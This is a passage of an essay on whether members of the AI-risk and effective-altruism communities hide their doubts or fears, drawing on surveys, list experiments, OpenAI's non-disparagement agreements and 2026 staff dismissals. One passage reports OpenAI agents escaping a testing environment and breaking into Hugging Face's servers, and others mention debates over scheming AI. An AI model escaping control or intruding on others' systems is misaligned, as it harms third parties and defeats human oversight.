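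More recent results support Moss. Pedersen and Moss analysed about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. Roughly 70% of respondents called AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. 35% chose AI risk as the single top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, found that the same two causes led in 2022, closely followed by biosecurity.

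Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of EA's resources to longtermist causes, and less engaged respondents 29.7%. Answers to whether effects on the very long-term future matter most had two peaks. In a February 2026 summary, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan calls engagement by far the strongest predictor of a person's priorities.

That pattern could come from evaporative cooling, if people who care less about AI become less involved. It could also come from persuasion, if people come to care about AI as they get more involved, or from hiring, if most of the available jobs are in AI safety. One survey can't separate these explanations, but a study that followed the same people for several years could.

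The EA Survey also can't show how many people doubt that AI is dangerous. The three in ten who did not rate AI risk near the top may believe in it and still think malaria nets do more good per dollar. They were willing to give that rating in a survey, but openly preferring malaria nets is much safer in EA than calling the fear of AI baseless.

### Who answers the survey

An anonymous survey will still undercount doubters if they are less likely than believers to respond. Someone who has lost interest in AI risk is presumably less keen than a believer to spend half an hour answering questions about it. In the invented community, 150 of the 850 remaining members were doubters. If a fifth of the doubters and two-fifths of the believers responded, 30 of the 310 respondents would be doubters. That is about 10%, compared with 18% of the community, even if everyone answered honestly.

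Survey incentives can also attract particular people. Alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey most often chose AI Safety Camp (37 of them), a training programme that was short of money, as the charity to receive their donation. One participant wrote that the $40 donation had strongly motivated them and that they weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. The same participant found in the company's data that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who had not. A headline figure for "alignment researchers" therefore depends a good deal on who is counted as one.

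Surveys of leaders are even more selective. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a small summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. titotal pointed out that people seldom become AI safety leaders unless they are already very concerned about AI. Many fields select people in the same way, which is why a poll of priests would be a poor test of whether God exists. The figure fairly summarizes what those 59 people think, but it doesn't show what well-informed people in general would conclude.

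### Why a wrong guess doesn't prove fear

Members can misjudge one another's views for many reasons other than fear of speaking. The most worried people may write more, and frightening forecasts spread further than dull ones. AE Studio suggested that effective altruists had mistaken large funders' priorities for those of the membership.

In the company's own data, effective altruists overestimated how highly their community valued intelligence by a factor of about two and a half, and underestimated how much it valued hard work and getting on with people. Members probably don't risk losing grants by praising hard work. If they can be so wrong about a harmless subject, their mistakes about AI could also arise without anyone being afraid to speak.

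Even if people in the community guess each other's views correctly, fear could still keep them quiet. Everyone in an office may know that the boss's plan is bad, know that everyone else knows, and still say nothing in the meeting. To show that people are afraid, researchers would need evidence that the same people answer differently when they think someone important is listening.

### How to look for hidden doubts

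Researchers can estimate how many people hide a view with a list experiment, which randomly divides respondents into two groups. People in the first group see four ordinary statements, such as "I have attended a conference this year", and report only how many are true of them. The second group does the same with those four statements plus "I think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction". Respondents don't say which statements are true of them, so researchers can't see anyone's answer to the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.90 and the second 2.08, the difference of 0.18 implies that about 18% of respondents hold the sensitive view. If only 10% of a third group admit to it when asked directly, then about 8% of respondents are hiding it.

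*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that people hide less than researchers tend to fear. The two methods usually differed by less than ten percentage points, and on some subjects by about zero. The gap was larger where people had more to lose. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, direct questions overstated support for authoritarian governments by about 14 points on average in studies where researchers expected people to exaggerate it. A safety researcher who fears for her grant has less to lose than a citizen of a dictatorship, so a gap above ten points would be surprising.

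According to Blair and colleagues, a person distorts an answer only if four things are true. She has someone in mind whose opinion matters to her, thinks this person could learn or guess her answer, thinks she knows which answer they want, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. A doubter who believes her funder doesn't care what she thinks therefore has no reason to lie, however many doubters there are. A survey could ask about each condition directly.

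List experiments are imprecise because the answers to the ordinary statements add a lot of noise. According to the corrected figures, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents beats a direct question only if dishonesty would distort the direct answer by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points. If people's counts typically vary by about one item, a list experiment on AE Studio's 125 researchers would have a margin of error of about 35 points either way, which makes it useless. With the 1,850 people in the EA Survey, the margin would be about nine points, too wide to detect the 8% in the example reliably.

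The averages can also conceal dishonest answers that cancel out. Doubters at a safety charity may hide their doubts, while worried engineers at an AI company may hide their worry. To detect this, researchers would need separate results for each group, which would require even more respondents.

Comparing public with private answers, as Luca Braghieri did with American students, would work better in a small community. If 1,000 people were split evenly between the two, and doubters made up 18% of the private answers and 10% of the public ones, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points, small enough to detect the eight-point gap. The researchers should count anyone who refuses to answer under their own name, since a cautious doubter may respond by refusing.

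Blair and colleagues assume that every respondent has a definite true answer, but Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen had none during the years she avoided the question. Surveys that follow the same people over time might at least show whether they stay undecided longer about AI than about other subjects.

### Biased testimony and the arguments about AI

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, partly because she has studied the arguments and partly because nearly every informed person she meets is worried. She then learns that many doubters in her circle keep quiet and that others have left. She should give less weight to the agreement around her, and her estimate should probably fall a little. But she has learned nothing new about how AI systems behave, so she has no reason to judge the arguments differently.

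How far her estimate should fall depends on how much she relied on other people. Someone who cannot follow the technical debate may have relied on them almost completely, in which case the distortion matters a lot. But the existence of hidden doubters does not disprove the risk. Some may have excellent reasons, while others may just find the subject tedious. In the invented community, most members believed in the danger even after every silent doubter was counted.

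Silence could do more serious damage if a doubter had a good objection and never published it. Believers would then have tested their case less thoroughly than they suppose. The practical remedy is to look for the strongest objections already in print and to pay capable sceptics to write more, as Open Philanthropy did with its essay prizes. One such objection is Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's argument against the idea that trained AI systems are likely to be schemers. Whether it succeeds depends on how training shapes a neural network. A poll showing that 40% of researchers secretly agreed with it, instead of 10%, would not settle that question.

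## Are the pressures on the other side as strong?

People who fear AI also have reasons to keep quiet, especially if they work for a company that builds it or need politicians to take them seriously. These pressures could make the community look less worried than it is, just as fear of losing friends could make it look more worried.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the spring of 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI. He expected the refusal to cost him his equity, about 85% of his family's net worth.

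The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May. She wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned and was probably worth millions of dollars.

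Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the provision, should have known, and was "genuinely embarrassed". Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity and carried Altman's signature, though he may not have read them before signing.

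OpenAI soon promised never to cancel vested equity. It also said it would release former employees from non-disparagement agreements in which only the employee had promised to stay quiet. One LessWrong writer pointed out that outsiders could not easily check this. Nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the release, and anyone still under the agreement could not say so.

If Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, Kokotajlo risked his without losing it. But he couldn't have known he would keep it when he refused to sign. He could have signed, kept the money and left. The threatened penalty was for speaking afterwards, so in Hirschman's terms it was a cost of voice more than of exit. It also applied to every kind of criticism, so a former employee who thought OpenAI exaggerated the dangers of its products would have faced the same threat.

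### Critics who stayed, and critics who quit

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. Two months later Miles Brundage, who led a team working on how to prepare for such AI, left after more than six years and made a similar complaint about limits on his published research, as Fortune (2024) reported. Brundage also hoped that more people would believe him after he left, since warnings from people in industry are often dismissed as hype.

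In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, signed a letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. About half the signers withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the specific allegations that accompanied the letter thin. Kokotajlo's only concrete allegation was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might have kept the signers from saying more. That is possible, but as with Kuran's silent doubters, outsiders would see much the same thing if the signers had little to reveal.

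In a more recent case, Jacob Coxon gave up equity by resigning but gained wide public attention. He left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but feared that the pressure to race would lead to it. His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees and Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with him. The next month he was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing at the speaker's request, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

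Nobody who has publicly stopped fearing AI seems to have had an audience as large as Coxon's 115 million readers. But Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and most people who quit over safety will not have such a large audience as consolation.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's own investigation. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, who helped run its safety programme.

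OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

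The three gave a very different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on ways to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three's joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case was about an executive's email account, which she could read because she had helped with recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't, and she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three also denied leaking a story about one of OpenAI's models to the press.

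OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of three researchers it dismissed and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

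Outsiders can't settle this. Someone leaking secrets might well use disappearing messages, but so might someone who just likes privacy, and the messages that could show which it was are presumably gone. In an earlier dispute of the same kind, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*. The official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers, but he said the company had told him that it would have given him only a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security.

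Self-censorship may depend more on what the remaining staff believe than on who was right. If they cannot tell which conversations with outsiders are allowed, the safest course is to avoid all of them. Korbak and colleagues argued that this was already happening, but they had an interest in making that claim and did not say how many people had been silenced. Sharing information looks much riskier than sharing an opinion. Their letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on slowing the pace of AI development, so they had been willing to put their alarm in writing, at least before the dismissals.

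The overlap between jobs and friendships in the AI risk community makes this worse. A safety researcher at OpenAI may have trained with people who now work at Redwood or METR and may see them at weekends. Her employer could regard an ordinary evening with old friends as contact with outside organisations.

### What people say in Washington

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that people who fear AI often lose their nerve around politicians. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered, "My worries are much bigger than that", and talked about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

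Soares saw the same timidity in SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of them friends, to say plainly that AI threatened human extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of the drafters concluded that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares thought politicians had taken it for routine regulation of an ordinary industry. He argued that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, but admitted that the evidence fitted both his view and the drafter's.

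His better evidence came from seeking endorsements for the book. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. But most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately was yet willing to praise it publicly. This is a fairly clear report of self-censorship, but it is second-hand and comes from an author who was asking readers to pre-order his book.

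Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute in 2012 and later joined Open Philanthropy, took up a related complaint on the EA Forum. Many people in the community say that it is hard to predict whether superintelligence will kill everyone, but that the chance is worryingly high. Muehlhauser was responding to someone who seemed to think that people choose this wording, over a flat prediction of doom, largely because of what one can say "in polite company". (titotal's remark about sceptics who hide their doubts was a reply to him.)

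Some people surely soften their language for this reason, but others use the milder wording because they believe it. One reader agreed with Soares about speaking plainly but did not think everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence. Readers can't tell from a moderate statement alone whether the person who made it toned it down out of fear or believes it.

The discussion also contained a small example of how sceptics' silence misleads believers. Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issues thought the chance of danger was really small. One reader brought up Quintin Pope, and another had met educated sceptics who put it at 1% or lower. Soares pointed out that he had allowed for exceptions. He may still have been right about most people, but such claims are easier to believe when sceptics keep quiet.

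Being openly afraid of AI has since become more acceptable in politics. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that by September 2026 some members of Congress were publicly demanding urgent action. Expressing such fear can still attract criticism. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that Senator Bernie Moreno had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of taking an "alarmist approach".

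### One person, two audiences

A policy analyst privately thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Her housemates, who all work in AI safety, put it at about 40%. When the subject comes up at dinner, she says "maybe 20", because she is tired and doesn't want reading suggestions. When she briefs a senator's staff the next morning, she talks about terrorists using AI to design weapons, because she worries that mentioning extinction would make her sound like a crank.

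Her housemates now think she nearly agrees with them, and the senator's staff think she is worried about a much smaller problem than the one that actually worries her. titotal and Soares could both use her as an example. If she later tells an interviewer that she feels pressure to hide her views on AI, the interviewer will have to ask which audience she means.

The two audiences can also be at the same company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies in the safety movement. An employee there might play down her fears to colleagues who are excited about their shares, and her confidence in the company to friends who think she shouldn't work there.

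### Changes of mind in both directions

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an EA conference and was dismayed by how much people talked about AI. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist could distract the movement from global poverty and animal welfare. Most effective altruists he knew thought the article was very bad. Matthews, who calls himself deeply averse to conflict, was sad about this but still thought he had a point.

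Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* (April 2026) that he was wrong not to take seriously the possibility that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. He also trusts the people who predicted this much more than he used to, partly because some of them forecast AI progress in 2025 very accurately. Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, so publishing the opposite conclusion would presumably be more awkward for him. But his main reason for changing his mind is the progress of AI since 2015, which anyone can check. A good record of predicting what AI can do is weaker evidence about whether it will escape human control.

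In *The Education of a Doomer*, the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) gives more specific reasons for moving from optimism to being "extremely concerned". He had expected alignment to be a normal engineering problem because early language models seemed so human. He now thinks that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success, has made the newest models more capable but also harder to understand and more prone to serious misbehaviour. He also used to assume that people would want to stay in charge, but after watching them let AI write their papers and settle their arguments, he expects them to hand over control voluntarily. He mentions no social pressure in either direction.

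Sarah Constantin changed her mind earlier, in about mid-2024, and less completely. In *Rethinking AI*, she withdrew the argument of her 2023 essay "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", which had relied on doubts that existing methods were on the way to producing real minds. She no longer had those doubts, partly because investors were funding the kind of ambitious, unfashionable research she had thought nobody would pay for. But she didn't know what to expect if human-level AI arrived. She wrote that emotionally she was "still not worried", and that her sympathies were mostly with AI developers.

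Nathan Young, by contrast, became less worried. In an EA Forum post written in about 30 minutes, some time after mid-2025, he said his estimate of the chance of doom had fallen from roughly 5% to 1%, though he was going by "vibes". He thought that AI revenue was spreading across more companies, which would make it easier for governments to keep control, and that public dislike of AI would help efforts to regulate it. He also noted that forecasts for human-level AI seemed to be moving later, and that people have often wrongly expected the end of the world. He still considered AI a very serious issue. A reader fairly asked how these points justified such a large drop, but that was hardly a punishment for changing his mind.

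### Fast progress and the shortage of departures

Few people in the AI risk community have said publicly that they no longer fear AI. Worry about the consequences of saying so could explain this, but so could the progress of AI, which has given many people a reason to keep fearing it.

A small number of farewell essays could mean that few members of a community have stopped believing in the danger, or that many have but don't dare to say so. Suppose 50 members would lose the belief in a year when AI disappoints everyone, but perhaps only ten would if AI improves quickly. If half of those ten say so publicly, there will be five farewell essays. There would also be five if 50 people had lost the belief and only one in ten had said so.

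People who would lose little by remaining sceptical can help us tell the explanations apart. If fast progress is responsible, they should be growing more worried too. Matthews (before he joined Coefficient Giving), Borretti and Sarah Constantin are roughly in this position, since none of them had to give up an established belief in AI catastrophe to say what they thought. This gives some support to the explanation from progress, but three essays are not a random sample, and people who become more worried tend to be welcomed by those who were worried first.

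Progress also helps explain why few people now leave because they think AI is overhyped, as Matthews did in 2015. It doesn't explain as well why few conclude that AI will be extremely powerful but fairly easy to control. Pope and Nora Belrose came to that view partly by studying how modern systems are trained, and each new model gives people more behaviour to study. It would therefore be more suspicious if few people left for this second reason, unless people had studied that behaviour and found it alarming, as Borretti did.

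### Why the two sides don't cancel

The table compares the main pressures on people who doubt the danger with those on people who fear it.

| Kind of cost | Doubting the danger | Voicing alarm or criticising a company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | None known | OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism, which it dropped in 2024 | Leaked documents and Altman's apology |
| Money | Grants for safety work end | Unvested equity, and at OpenAI once a threat to vested equity | Published grant terms; Kokotajlo's and Coxon's accounts |
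| Dismissal | No public case found | Three people at OpenAI in 2026, for disputed reasons | Statements from both sides |
| Friendship | Some reported losses | Little public evidence | Personal testimony |
| Standing | Long rebuttals or little attention | Accusations of alarmism or hype | Forum threads, anecdotes and news reports |

The pressure on frightened employees is much better documented. A contract can leak, a dismissed employee can publish a letter, and reporters want to hear from anyone who thinks a famous company is dangerous. A friend who stops calling leaves no such record. Comparing the number of known cases would therefore make the pressure on employees look relatively stronger than it is. It could still be the stronger of the two, since few people in the community could lose 85% of their family's wealth by admitting a doubt.

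There is also no sensible way to weigh lost equity against lost friendships. OpenAI removed the threat to vested equity with a promise soon after the threat became public, but no organisation can promise that a researcher's housemates will enjoy her company as much as before. Pay complicates the comparison further, because the companies that can dismiss an alarmed employee also offer some doubters much more money to leave safety work.

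Even if the two pressures were equally strong, they would usually mislead different people. The policy analyst told her housemates her estimate was 20% and left the senator's staff thinking it was perhaps 1%. The average is close to her real estimate of 10%, but neither group heard that figure, so her housemates have one fewer doubter to argue with and the senator has one fewer warning to consider.

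Sometimes the pressures may add up instead. An OpenAI researcher with mixed views might avoid telling her colleagues that the company is reckless or her friends that they exaggerate. If many people like her say nothing, most of the people still speaking will be sure either that AI is safe or that it isn't.
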